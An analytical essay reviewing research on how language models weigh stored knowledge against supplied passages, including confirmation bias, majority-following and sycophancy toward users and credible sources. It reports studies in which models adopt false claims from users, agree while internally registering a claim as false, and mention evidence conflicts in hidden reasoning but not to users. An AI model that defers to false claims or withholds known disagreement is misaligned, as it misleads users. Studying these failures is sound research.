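Psychologists use the term "confirmation bias" for several habits. *CogBias* (2026) lists testing only cases where a hypothesis predicts success, reading ambiguous evidence as support, and remembering selectively. Research on language models uses the term for a different mix of behaviors.

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how eleven models look for evidence, using a version of a task that psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960. The model sees three numbers that satisfy a hidden rule, guesses the rule, and proposes another three numbers to learn whether they also satisfy the hidden rule. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6, the hidden rule is "increasing numbers", and the model guesses "even numbers". The model can discover its mistake by proposing 1, 3 and 5, but not by proposing 8, 10 and 12, which fit both rules.

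Most models mainly proposed numbers that fitted their guess about the rule. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3-32B made 14 proposals that contradicted its guess for every 100 that fitted it, and Gemini 2.5 Pro made 66. Models that tried more contradicting cases found the rule more often, and prompts that encouraged such tests raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Testing cases that fit can still help by exposing a guess that is broader than the true rule, but Jhaveri and colleagues mostly used broad rules.

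A model can also agree with a view because the prompt states it, which researchers usually call sycophancy. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026), models shifted towards answers that the prompt attributed to other people or models, and shifted most when the prompt attributed them to human experts. This influence can move a model away from its stored knowledge as easily as towards it.

Experiments with opposing passages measure whether a model gives extra weight to the evidence that matches its stored answer. The researchers choose the evidence for both sides, so the model doesn't have to search for any.

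### One passage on each side

Xie and colleagues showed each model two passages in random order, one written by the model to support its stored answer and one written by ChatGPT to support a different answer. The first two columns below give memorisation ratios on PopQA. The last column gives the share of each model's stored answers that were right, calculated from its results without passages and excluding questions it declined to answer.

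| Model | Contradicting passages only | One passage on each side | Stored answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 50% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 61.9% | 51% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 33% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 58.4% | 24% |

GPT-4's ratio is 61.9% in one of the paper's tables and 65.4% in another. The other four models scored between 45.9% and 58.4%.

On StrategyQA, the yes-or-no reasoning questions, the ratios ranged from 50.0% for ChatGPT to 87.0% for Vicuna-7B. These ratios exclude "uncertain" replies, which ChatGPT gave to a third of the questions and PaLM 2 to 42%. Hardly any replies on PopQA were uncertain, so its figures are easier to interpret.

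### Which baseline answers which question

Xie and colleagues base their diagnosis mainly on the jump from the first column to the second. This comparison measures the effect of adding an agreeing passage, and it makes every model look biased. But even a model with no stored knowledge, choosing at random between two equally good passages, would go from 0% to 50%, so most of the jump is what you'd expect from any model that reads both passages.

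An even split is a better baseline for judging whether stored knowledge affected the choice. GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 7B chose their stored answers more often than that, and ChatGPT chose its stored answers slightly less often. But this baseline assumes that the two passages were equally persuasive, and for ChatGPT they probably weren't.

In the test where Xie and colleagues cut one of ChatGPT's two passages to a bare answer, ChatGPT chose a bare stored answer over a full passage far more often than it chose a bare contradicting answer over one. If the contradicting passages were more persuasive, a reader without stored knowledge would have shown the opposite pattern. So ChatGPT probably leaned towards its stored answers, and the stronger passages on the other side hid this preference when both passages were given in full.

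Neither baseline can show that the preference was a mistake, because well-founded knowledge deserves some weight. To judge that, we need to know how often the stored answers were right. On PopQA, the contradicting passage gave the true answer whenever the stored one was wrong. Always choosing the true answer would have meant keeping about 24% of Llama 2 7B's stored answers, but the model kept 58.4%. A model relying only on its overall error rate, about three in four, would have chosen the contradicting passage almost every time. PaLM 2 also kept far more stored answers than were correct, GPT-4 somewhat more, and ChatGPT slightly fewer.

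These comparisons are rough. The accuracy figures include unstable answers that the researchers later removed, and the remaining answers may have been correct more often. A model could also keep the right number of answers without keeping the correct ones.

The ratio also rose with the popularity of a question's subject, which PopQA measures by monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-4 kept about 80% of its stored answers on the most popular subjects. Xie and colleagues describe this as a stronger confirmation bias, but I think "bias" is misleading here. Models' stored answers are generally more accurate for popular subjects, so relying on them more for those subjects is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rise would be a fault only if it exceeded the improvement in accuracy.

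### The order of the passages

For some models, the order of the two passages mattered more than which one agreed with the stored answer. These are the memorisation ratios on PopQA in each order:

| Model | Agreeing passage first | Contradicting passage first |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 46.7% | 40.1% |
| GPT-4 | 60.9% | 62.7% |
| PaLM 2 | 38.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.3% | 82.8% |

Llama 2 7B tended to follow whichever passage came last. Its ratio moved by almost 50 points between the two orders, so its average of 58.4% combines two very different behaviours. GPT-4 hardly responded to order, which makes its preference the most convincing of the four. On StrategyQA, Llama 2 7B was steady (84.0% and 86.2%) and ChatGPT varied more (59.5% and 42.2%), so a model's sensitivity to order can vary between datasets.

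On PopQA, three of the four models gave the contradicting answer more than half the time when supporting evidence came first and a contradicting document second. Jeripity Venkata's summary of the finding as stubborn resistance in this order overstates the PopQA result.

### Familiar wording

Another weakness of the one-against-one test is that ChatGPT wrote all the contradicting passages, while each tested model wrote its own agreeing one. Every model except ChatGPT was therefore choosing between its own writing and another model's, and may have favoured its own wording regardless of the facts it had stored. ChatGPT, which wrote both of its passages, had the lowest ratio of all eight models on both question sets, as we would expect if the other models favoured their own wording.

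*Blinded by Generated Contexts* offers some support. On Natural Questions, where a machine-written passage competed with one from Wikipedia, Llama 2 13B followed the machine-written passage 69.9% of the time when it had written that passage itself and 62.4% when GPT-3.5 had. GPT-3.5 showed almost no difference (67.8% for its own passages and 67.2% for Llama's). Neither passage matched the model's stored answer in these cases, so that answer can't explain Llama's preference. However, the sets of questions differed somewhat. An effect of seven or eight percentage points would be about as large as Llama 2 7B's entire preference in the test by Xie and colleagues.

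Familiar wording can't be the full explanation. Chen and colleagues found that models had no general preference for their own writing when they had only paraphrased human passages. A bare answer also contains almost no wording to recognise, yet with ChatGPT, bare answers that matched its stored knowledge did much better than those that contradicted it.

In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, stored knowledge wasn't the main cause of the preference for machine-written text. GPT-3.5's preference score was about the same (0.68 compared with 0.66 overall) on questions where its own answer and the answers in the two passages all differed. Stored knowledge could still matter when one passage matches it.

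### Right and wrong stored answers

Preferring stored knowledge does the most harm if models keep their wrong answers more often than their right ones. Jin and colleagues concluded that capable models do this. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, ChatGPT kept 19.6% of its right answers and 39.4% of its wrong ones, a smaller gap than on Natural Questions. The researchers compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in a field overestimate their ability.

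The conclusion depends heavily on ChatGPT's results. On Natural Questions, six of the seven other models kept their right answers at least slightly more often. Llama 2 13B kept its right answers less often, by nine points, and its gap on TriviaQA was two points.

ChatGPT's gap may also be partly due to the passages. ChatGPT wrote the false ones, while the true ones apparently came from Wikipedia, and the version tested, GPT-3.5, strongly favours machine-written text over Wikipedia. It may have abandoned right answers easily because the passages contradicting them were better suited to the question. By another of the paper's measures, ChatGPT looks less resistant to correction. When its stored answer was wrong, its replies contained on average 62.6% of the words of the true answer and 39.2% of the words of the stored one.

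When Jin and colleagues mixed true, false and irrelevant passages, all eight models kept right answers more often than wrong ones. For ChatGPT, the ratios were 69.2% and 51.8%. This difference may come from the passages rather than from better judgement, because the true passages supported the right answers, while the false ones were not designed to support the models' own errors.

To test matching evidence directly, they then had each model write a passage supporting its stored answer and added that passage to the others. The models chose evidence that agreed with their stored answers more often than evidence that conflicted with them, whether those answers were right or wrong. This replicates the finding by Xie and colleagues with different questions, but it has the same problem of familiar wording, since each model wrote the supporting passage itself. If the set was otherwise balanced,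 adding the passage also gave the stored answer a majority.

*When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026) gave six models two conflicting passages in different languages. The models did best when their stored knowledge was right in both languages. When the language of the question called up a wrong belief, that belief could suppress correct evidence in the other language. A tendency to rely on stored knowledge would explain both results, without a separate tendency to favor errors.

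### When the passage only mentions the stored answer

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) looked only at wrong stored answers and supplied human-written documents containing the right ones. Across six sets of questions, Llama 2 7B kept its wrong answer in 0.4% to 3.4% of cases. On Natural Questions this works out at a memorisation ratio of about 1.7%, compared with 12.9% for the same model in the experiment by Jin and colleagues. The prompts probably explain some of the difference, since Kortukov and colleagues chose the most accurate prompt they could find and told the model to extract the answer from the document.

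In the few cases where the model kept its stored answer, that answer appeared somewhere in the document 32% to 88% of the time, depending on the question set, compared with 5% to 28% across all cases. The document sometimes mentioned the stored answer without supporting it. For example, when asked for the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model stuck with Beyoncé, although the document said that Coldplay headlined it with Beyoncé and Bruno Mars as guests.

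The researchers tested whether mentioning the stored answer was enough by adding it to the end of the document after the words "Unrelated text". Llama 2 7B then kept 12.5% of its wrong answers on Natural Questions, up from 1.4%. On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, the share rose from 0.4% to 12.0%, and correct answers fell from 90.3% to 77.3%.

This is better evidence of a bias than the one-against-one test. A name that the prompt labels as unrelated adds no evidence, however good the model's stored knowledge is, so it shouldn't change the answer. The experiment still needs a control, because the models might sometimes have answered with any plausible wrong name in the same place. Removing the stored answer from documents that already contained it cut the share of wrong answers that the models kept by less than two percentage points, and in most cases it didn't make them more accurate.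 Kortukov and colleagues suspect that some of the original errors were simply reading mistakes.

### Measuring the weight on prior knowledge

A choice between two answers doesn't show how firmly a model held either of them, a point that Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, illustrate with coin tosses. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, therefore recorded the probability that a model gave to each answer before it saw any evidence. They then supplied one candidate answer, in a user's message or as the output of a tool, and fitted this equation:

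log odds after the evidence = weight × log odds before + effect of the evidence

Bayes' rule requires a weight of 1 on prior knowledge. A model that counted its prior knowledge twice would have a weight above 1. Every weight Kawada and Kellis measured was below 1. On arithmetic problems, nine models had weights between 0.20 and 0.65.

In the earlier worked example, one passage raised the rival answer's probability from 5% to 30%. If the model gave its prior a weight of 0.4 instead of 1, the same passage would raise the probability to 71%, and the model would switch answers when it shouldn't.

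The models were still easier to persuade of answers they already found likely, including their own typical mistakes. A model can therefore prefer evidence that matches its prior knowledge and still give that knowledge too little weight, so the preference alone doesn't show that a model overweights what it knows. However, these experiments supplied only one candidate answer at a time, and a model can calculate a sum, whereas it has to recall who produced a film. Nobody has yet shown that models weigh prior knowledge the same way when the question concerns a stored fact and the passages support competing answers.

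A low weight on the model's current view might also explain some effects of order. If a model discounts that view whenever new evidence arrives, it discounts the first passage when it reads the second. It would then favour the later passage, as Llama 2 7B and PaLM 2 did, but ChatGPT leaned towards the earlier one.

*Martingale Score* (2025) proposes a test for entrenchment that doesn't require knowing the right answers. A reasoner that follows Bayes' rule can't predict which way its confidence will move next, because it would already have taken any predictable change into account. If a model reliably becomes more confident in whatever it favoured at the start, it is entrenching its view and not just using good prior knowledge.

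### Revising an earlier answer

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) tested how newer models revise conclusions during a conversation. Each conversation sets out general rules about things with invented names, such as "Kitylu", and then reveals new facts one at a time. After each fact, the model answers yes, no or unknown to whether a given conclusion holds. Because the names are invented, the model has no stored answer, but it may stick to its own previous reply.

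The researchers took the cases in which the model had just answered yes and calculated:

bias gap = accuracy after a supporting fact − accuracy after a defeating fact

Some conversations used general rules with exceptions, and others used properties that a category passes down to its members:

| Model | Rules with exceptions | Inherited properties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.00 |
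| Qwen3-32B | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.09 | 0.25 |

On rules with exceptions, GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after only 3.5% of defeating facts. But a model could show a gap in accuracy between supporting and defeating facts without weighing evidence unfairly. The right answer after a supporting fact is still yes, so a model that always repeated its last reply, or always said yes, would have a gap of 1. A fairer test would include conversations in which the model had answered no and a new fact restored the conclusion. None of the five conditions in the analysis covers that case.

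The models often failed to apply facts that they had interpreted correctly. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion, but gave the right answer about the conclusion itself only 20.3% of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, the figures were 85.1% and 14.9%.

The order of these two questions also mattered. When the researchers asked about the effect of the fact first, Qwen3-32B recognised 41.4% of defeating facts, down from 80.3%, and its bias gap grew from 0.67 to 0.82. A mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4 had no gap in the original order but a gap of 0.26 in the new one. Reasoning almost removed Qwen3-32B's gap in the original order, but the researchers tested no other model both with and without reasoning.

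## Majority-following when passages disagree

Majority-following means choosing the answer that more of the supplied passages support. A search usually returns more than two documents, and they seldom split evenly between answers. Xie and colleagues tested for majority-following in 2023 by giving models two to four passages in random order and varying how many supported the stored answer.

They already had one machine-written passage for each side. For the larger sets they added human-written texts that supported the true answer, and then had ChatGPT write more passages, up to a maximum of two on each side. These are the memorisation ratios for ChatGPT and GPT-4, in their March 2023 versions:

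| Passages for and against the stored answer | ChatGPT, PopQA | GPT-4, PopQA | ChatGPT, StrategyQA | GPT-4, StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for, 2 against | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% | 13.0% |
| 1 for, 2 against | 30.0% | 50.3% | 26.8% | 46.0% |
| 1 for, 1 against | 43.0% | 65.4% | 50.0% | 72.8% |
| 2 for, 2 against | 63.3% | 75.4% | 48.9% | 72.9% |
| 2 for, 1 against | 86.2% | 91.0% | 72.6% | 88.7% |
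| 2 for, 0 against | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.7% |

Both models gave the stored answer more often as its share of the passages grew. A single supporting passage made a large difference even when outnumbered. With two contradicting passages, it raised GPT-4's ratio on PopQA from 8.9% to 50.3%.

Most of the other six models behaved similarly. On StrategyQA, however, Vicuna-7B hardly followed the majority, keeping 86.1% of its stored answers when two of three passages contradicted them. PaLM 2's ratio on PopQA was 15.8% both with no supporting passage and with one. This may be a copying error in the paper, because the same change raised PaLM 2's ratio on StrategyQA from 18.1% to 52.9%.

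### Numbers and stored knowledge

On PopQA, GPT-4 followed a two-to-one majority of passages 91% of the time when the majority supported its stored answer, but only about half the time when the majority opposed it. For ChatGPT the figures were 86% and 70%. A model that only counted passages would follow the majority equally often in both cases, so ChatGPT was closer to simple counting than GPT-4.

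Xie and colleagues don't try to separate the two influences, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a model has a fixed lean towards its stored answer and that a two-to-one majority has the same strength whichever side it is on. In log odds, where separate influences add up, this gives:

log odds with a supporting majority = lean + majority effect

log odds with an opposing majority = lean − majority effect

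Averaging the log odds of a model's two rates cancels the majority effect and leaves the model's lean toward its stored answer. ChatGPT's rates of 86.2% and 30.0% on PopQA correspond to log odds of 1.83 and −0.85. These average 0.49, so ChatGPT should keep its stored answer about 62% of the time when the passages are evenly divided. GPT-4's log odds of 2.31 and 0.01 average 1.16, which corresponds to about 76%.

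The majority effect is half the difference between the two figures, which is 1.34 for ChatGPT and 1.15 for GPT-4. GPT-4's lean was about as strong as the effect of a two-to-one majority, so an opposing majority left it near 50%. ChatGPT's lean was much weaker than the majority effect. Both leans may reflect more than stored knowledge, since they would also include any difference in quality between the passages on the two sides.

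Whether GPT-4 should have kept its stored answers depends on how reliable they were. A model should often keep a well-founded answer against a two-to-one majority, because that majority adds only as much evidence as one independent source. But only about half of GPT-4's stored answers on PopQA were right, so keeping them was useful only if it mostly kept the right ones. The published ratios combine right and wrong answers, so they can't be used to check this.

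### Why two even splits gave different results

The estimates of 62% and 76% are close to the ratios with two passages on each side (63.3% and 75.4%), but not to those with one passage on each side (43.0% and 65.4%). The same calculation comes within five points of the two-against-two result for six of the eight models, but is 14 points too low for PaLM 2 and 17 too low for Llama 2 70B.

Any rule that treats the passages on both sides alike should give the same result for both even splits, because the passages cancel out. Xie and colleagues interpret the rise as confirmation bias that becomes more obvious as supporting evidence accumulates. A general tendency should also appear on StrategyQA, but it doesn't for ChatGPT or GPT-4. The calculation predicts 50% for ChatGPT and 72% for GPT-4 on that dataset, and the results for both even splits are within about a point of these predictions. The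 passages used for PopQA are therefore a more likely cause of the rise.

The human-written passages are an obvious possible cause, because they appeared only in the larger sets. If models prefer machine-written text to Wikipedia, as *Blinded by Generated Contexts* found, a Wikipedia passage would strengthen the true side less than a machine-written one would. For Llama 2 7B, whose stored answers were mostly wrong, the true side was usually the contradicting one, so this would raise the ratio. It is a poor explanation for ChatGPT and GPT-4, because their stored answers were right about half the time and the effect should roughly cancel out.

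Another possibility is that the additional passages for the stored answer were more persuasive than the original ones. Each model wrote its original passage as background to an answer, whereas ChatGPT wrote the contradicting passage to argue for a claim. If ChatGPT wrote the additional supporting passages to argue for a claim too, the stored answer would have had more persuasive support in the larger sets.

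Even this doesn't fit perfectly, because the estimates from the two-to-one cases are too high. If the added passages were the only difference, and each passage contributed a fixed amount, those estimates would fall halfway between the two even splits, at 53% for ChatGPT and 71% for GPT-4. Results broken down by who wrote each passage would help settle this. Until then, the log-odds calculation is best read as a summary of the larger sets, not as a law of how models combine passages.

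### True and false passages in unequal numbers

People using a search assistant care more about whether the majority is right than whether it matches the model's stored answer. Jin and colleagues therefore varied the ratio of true to false passages, from two true and none false to none true and two false, in contexts of 5, 10 or 20 passages. They tested only Llama 2 7B, on Natural Questions. The model leaned towards whichever kind of passage was more frequent, a pattern they call majority rule.

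They published that result as a chart without printing its values, but they do give figures for when ten passages included equal numbers of true and false ones. Llama 2 7B's replies then contained, on average, 42.6% of the words in the true answer and 49.6% of the words in the false one. Without false passages, they contained 61.9% of the words in the true answer. So the model leaned slightly towards the false answer even when the numbers were equal. Its memorisation ratio was 49.8% when its stored answer was right and 14.9% when that answer was wrong. The true passages also supported the right answers, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of stored knowledge alone.

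*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports a similar trend in two later models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Both abandoned correct stored answers more readily as the share of false passages rose, and the effect was stronger in Llama 3.1.

A model can also leave out a true answer because fewer passages support it, even when no passage is false. The question "When was Michael Jordan born?" has one answer for the basketball player (1963) and another for a professor of the same name (1956). Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, gave Llama 3.3 70B 200 questions of this kind. One document supported one correct answer, while one, two or three supported the other. The model's score fell by up to 8% as the imbalance grew, which the researchers attribute to the model leaving out the answer with less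 support.

In a second test, each of the two valid answers had one document, and the researchers added one to three documents promoting the same kind of falsehood, such as a birth year of 1998, made by swapping names or dates in real texts. The score fell by 46%. A false majority seems to do far more damage than an imbalance between true answers, but the scoring makes the two hard to compare. A reply counted as correct only if it gave every valid answer and no false one. A model that listed all three birth years would fail, even though it hadn't followed the majority or dropped a true answer.

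Both the kind and the number of false passages can matter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) tested GPT-4.1 on health questions with sets of documents, most of them harmful. When the harmful documents were texts with their facts inverted, 26.04% of the model's answers agreed with the correct position. With what the paper calls "Liar" documents, only 4.35% did. A rule that only counted documents would not produce that difference.

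### Agreement with the majority on contested questions

*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested larger and more natural sets of documents, taken from Google searches on 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions, such as "Does caffeine improve long-term memory?" Each question had about nine documents. After reading all of them, four models agreed with the majority in 68% to 73% of cases.

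Models that appear to follow the majority of documents may have agreed with it already. Llama 3.1 70B sided with the majority 69% of the time, yet reading the documents changed only 12.1% of its answers. If both figures describe the same answers, at least about 57% matched the majority before the model read anything. This would be unsurprising, since models learn from much the same web that the search engine covers. Measuring the majority's influence would require looking only at questions where the majority disagreed with the model's initial answer.

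In Naphade's next experiment, on a sample of 200 questions, the models received only documents that opposed their initial answer, up to ten per question. They changed their answer in 63% to 68% of cases, usually after one or two documents. The models therefore kept about a third of their answers despite unanimous opposition, whereas on PopQA GPT-4 gave up over 90% of its stored answers when given two contradicting passages. The difference may arise because Naphade's questions are contested, so a model can have learned arguments for its answer as well as the answer itself.

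When Naphade started with one document on each side and then added more opposing ones, the models changed their answers less often and needed more documents to change them. This matches the strong effect of a single supporting passage on GPT-4 in 2023. In the unanimous test, though, paraphrases of one document changed more answers than distinct documents did, so this result doesn't establish that the models were counting sources.

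### People also choose the majority answer

People often do the same when search results disagree. In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025) collected up to ten Google results for each of about 1,500 unambiguous factual questions. The results gave conflicting answers to about a quarter of the questions. Twelve annotators, who had passed a qualification exam, chose the answer they thought correct and picked their reasons from a list.

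The reason annotators gave most often was that more results supported the answer. They also often cited trust in the source and their own memory or common sense, and less often the date of publication. They could give several reasons, so those who chose "majority" may not have relied on counting alone. They chose from a list, which may have suggested reasons they wouldn't have given unprompted.

"Majority" is also a loose term here, because only 29% of the questions with conflicting results had an answer supported by at least half of the results. For the rest, an annotator who chose the most popular answer chose one that most of the results didn't support.

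Liu and colleagues then told three models to use a majority vote when the results conflicted. On roughly 200 test questions with conflicts, exact matches with the annotators' answers changed very little:

| Model | Ordinary instruction | Told to use a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 40.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 35.8% | 37.7% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 42.5% | 44.9% |

The differences amount to four or five questions per model. The models may already have been following the majority, or they may have been bad at counting the support for each answer. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. The scoring should also have favoured majority-following, because the "correct" answers came from annotators who often relied on the majority. An expert who checked 50 examples agreed with 88% of the annotators' answers, so those answers are reasonably good, but they aren't an independent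 test of whether the majority was right.

### Choosing, abstaining and reporting the disagreement

If two passages say Ransohoff produced *The Cardinal* and two say Preminger, a model can pick one, decline to answer, or explain that the sources disagree. Xie and colleagues let models decline by including "uncertain" among the choices.

On PopQA, the models rarely answered "uncertain", even with two passages on each side. ChatGPT did so 1.3% of the time and GPT-4 3.4%, compared with 33.9% and 22.2% on StrategyQA. ChatGPT's abstentions on StrategyQA were sensible in one respect, since they were most frequent when the passages were evenly divided and fell to 5.6% when both passages opposed the stored answer and 1.2% when both supported it. It is less clear why the models abstain so much more often on reasoning questions than on factual ones, such as a film credit, when the passages are just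 as divided.

A model's internal uncertainty doesn't reliably reflect disagreement between passages either. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) used biomedical questions, each with one correct and one incorrect document. Adding the incorrect document to the correct one made the models less certain. But adding the correct document before the incorrect one made four models more certain, even though the context now contained a contradiction. A system that warned users only when the model was uncertain would miss some of these conflicts.

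Models can usually recognise a disagreement when asked about it. In Naphade's tests, they detected conflicts at least 89.8% of the time and identified which side a document supported at least 76.2% of the time. They mention conflicts much less often when not asked, doing so in only about a third of the justifications that Luo and colleagues collected.

In tests by Luo and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open-weight models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, which chat interfaces often hide, than in the justifications they gave the user. Claude Sonnet 5 did the opposite. When the researchers replaced multiple-choice questions with realistic tasks, the models flagged nearly all of the least plausible false documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones, which are the ones a user most needs help with. These tests used a single passage, so the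 rates could be different when the passages also contradict each other.

In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) tested how models write about conflicting documents. They gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B web pages from ConflictingQA and asked for three-paragraph reports on 100 subjects. They then split each report into claims and checked every claim against every document. In reports written without special instructions, 51% to 54% of the claims were supported by at least one document and contradicted by at least one other.

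The researchers also calculated, for each claim:

share of opposition = contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

For GPT-5.4 Mini this averaged 0.146 over all claims. Dividing by the 51% of claims that were disputed gives about 0.28, or roughly five supporting documents for every two contradicting ones. So when the model made a disputed claim, most of the relevant documents usually supported it. The true majorities may have been narrower, because the researchers counted a document as supporting a claim if it supported any part of it.

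Telling the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts hardly helped. GPT-5.4 Mini's share of disputed claims fell from 51.3% to 50.4%, and to 50.2% with more detailed rules. Qwen3-32B's fell from 53.9% to 52.0% but rose to 55.8% with the detailed rules. This is partly because of how disputed claims are counted. A report that accurately says one source supports a claim and another rejects it may count as two disputed claims, while a single sentence combining both views would count as none. The scores therefore probably understate how often the models acknowledged a disagreement.

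Telling a model about a conflict can also lead it to follow the wrong majority. In a separate test, the researchers had models answer questions with search results, told them which of their claims were in dispute, and asked them to answer again. One model first said, correctly, that Singapore bans only importing and selling gum, not chewing it. After the feedback, it said that chewing gum is illegal and cited four documents that it described as authoritative. Such reversals affected only 2% to 4% of the disputed answers that were initially correct.

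## Resisting false passages without ignoring true ones

Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Adopting a false passage looks similar, but the right remedy depends on whether the two have the same cause. If models defer to users only because training taught them to seek approval, developers could correct that without changing how models use documents. But if models revise their answers in response to almost anything in the context, a remedy for sycophancy could also make them ignore accurate passages.

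*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) sets three conditions for sycophancy: the user gives a cue, the model shifts towards it, and the model's judgement becomes less sound as a result. Adopting a claim from a search result that no user has endorsed isn't sycophancy by this definition, because the user gave no cue. The same process inside the model could still produce both sycophancy and the adoption of such claims.

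### Users compared with other sources

Shapira and colleagues tested this on four GPT-5.6 and Claude 5 models. They took questions the models could answer, kept a wrong answer fixed and varied its source. The source was the user ("I believe the answer is..."), a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several agreeing sources, or a lookup tool the model called.

Sources that seemed credible influenced models more than users' opinions did. When the user and a credible source endorsed different wrong options, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's option. The lookup tool was among the most influential sources, but most models shifted nearly as much when the user merely said that a tool had returned the answer, which anyone can claim.

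Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found something similar with true information. After a wrong answer, they gave four small open-weight models accurate information, either labelled as a reference note or presented as the user's personal opinion. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 60.7% of its errors with the reference note and 53.9% with the user's opinion. Gemma 3 4B corrected 59.8% and 44.7%. If pleasing the user were the main influence, the user's version should have worked better. However, that version began with "I think", which may have made the same facts sound less certain.

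Shapira and colleagues tested whether models agree with a user because the user will read the answer. They told the models that only factual correctness would count, and that either the user would see the answer and could respond, or only an independent grader would see it. The user's false claim had about the same effect in both cases.

The models could have produced this result by ignoring the instructions, so the researchers added a second task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the reply. They also asked the models directly who would see the reply. These checks confirmed that the models could distinguish replies the user would receive from those the user would not, and could act on that difference when it affected their points.

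### What preference training explains

The usual explanation of sycophancy is preference training. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to predict which replies they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to write replies that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer agreement, the scores will reward it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this makes a model more sycophantic. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies get one score and all correcting replies get another, their result reduces to:

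odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(training pressure × reward gap)

The reward gap is the score for agreeing minus the score for correcting, and the training pressure is how strongly training favours high scores. Suppose their combined effect is to triple the odds of agreeing. A model that agreed with a false claim 20% of the time would then agree 43% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time would agree only about 3% of the time. Preference training therefore does the most damage where the model was already unsure. In the experiments, reward gaps were common and changed the models' behaviour in every configuration considered.

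The two accounts are compatible, because one is about how training creates a tendency and the other is about how general that tendency is. The source experiments count against the idea that models defer only to please users. But preference training may still contribute to the deference, since an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

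The audience test is weaker evidence against the preference-training account than it may seem. Training could have produced a habit of agreeing with users that persists regardless of who reads the answer. It could also have strengthened deference to experts and documents, if people preferred replies that accepted what those sources said. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to test the same model before and after preference training, with claims from users and from documents, but Shapira and colleagues used only finished models.

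*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) argues that a model can agree without changing its judgement. But this kind of evidence wouldn't necessarily distinguish agreement with users from agreement with documents. Sutradhar and Roger found words such as "false" in a model's translated internal activity when it went along with a false fact in its prompt.

### The trade-off between resistance and acceptance

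A model that ignored everything in its context would never be sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues therefore added questions that the models had got wrong and suggested the right answers, so that half the suggestions were true and half were false. Claude Opus 5 followed the user in 21% of cases and a credible source in 27%, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus 5 would look much better if judged only on its response to users, but it also rejected most claims from credible sources.

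These averages combine errors with corrections, but they still put bounds on each. If Opus 5 had accepted every true correction from a credible source, its rate would have been at least 50%. Its rate was 27%, so it accepted at most 54% of them. Sonnet 5 adopted at least 96% of the credible sources' false claims, based on its 98% rate, and at least 56% of the users' false claims, based on its 78% rate.

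Sonnet 5's deference to users is hard to defend, but its deference to credible sources may be partly reasonable because it couldn't check them. Whether Opus 5 changed its answers too rarely depends on how confident it should have been in them. When there are only two possible answers, evidence from a source that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9, which is enough to overturn an answer with an 80% chance of being right but not one with a 95% chance.

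The researchers then tried to reduce sycophancy in each model. One system prompt asked the model to avoid being overly agreeable, and a stronger one told it to treat the user's claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer just because the user pushed back. Neither prompt mentioned other sources. On two small open-weight models, the researchers also tried steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it processes the prompt.

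These measures lowered adoption of claims from credible sources as well as from users. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the four leading models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones. These correlations are better evidence of a link than the contrast between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, because two models may differ in how readily they change their answers.

However, the two reductions can be highly correlated and still differ greatly in size. A prompt that cut deference to users by 40 points and deference to credible sources by 4 would be worth using, and several prompts with that ratio would give a correlation of 1. The correlations also cover only a few models and remedies, and they don't separate lost corrections from avoided errors.

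*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) illustrates why the size of each effect matters. Steering Llama 3 8B away from sycophancy also made it agree less with correct statements, which a test using only one side of each question had missed. But the steering affected sycophantic agreement far more than factual agreement, even when the two started at similar levels.

### Removing 1,000 parameters

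Shapira and colleagues removed parameters from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to test whether the two behaviours depend on the same parts of a model. They collected 512 cases in which each model had given in to a user, and estimated how much removing each parameter would reduce the probability of those replies. They protected the parameters that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. Of the rest, they set the 1,000 with the largest estimated reductions to zero, which is about one in ten million of the model's parameters.

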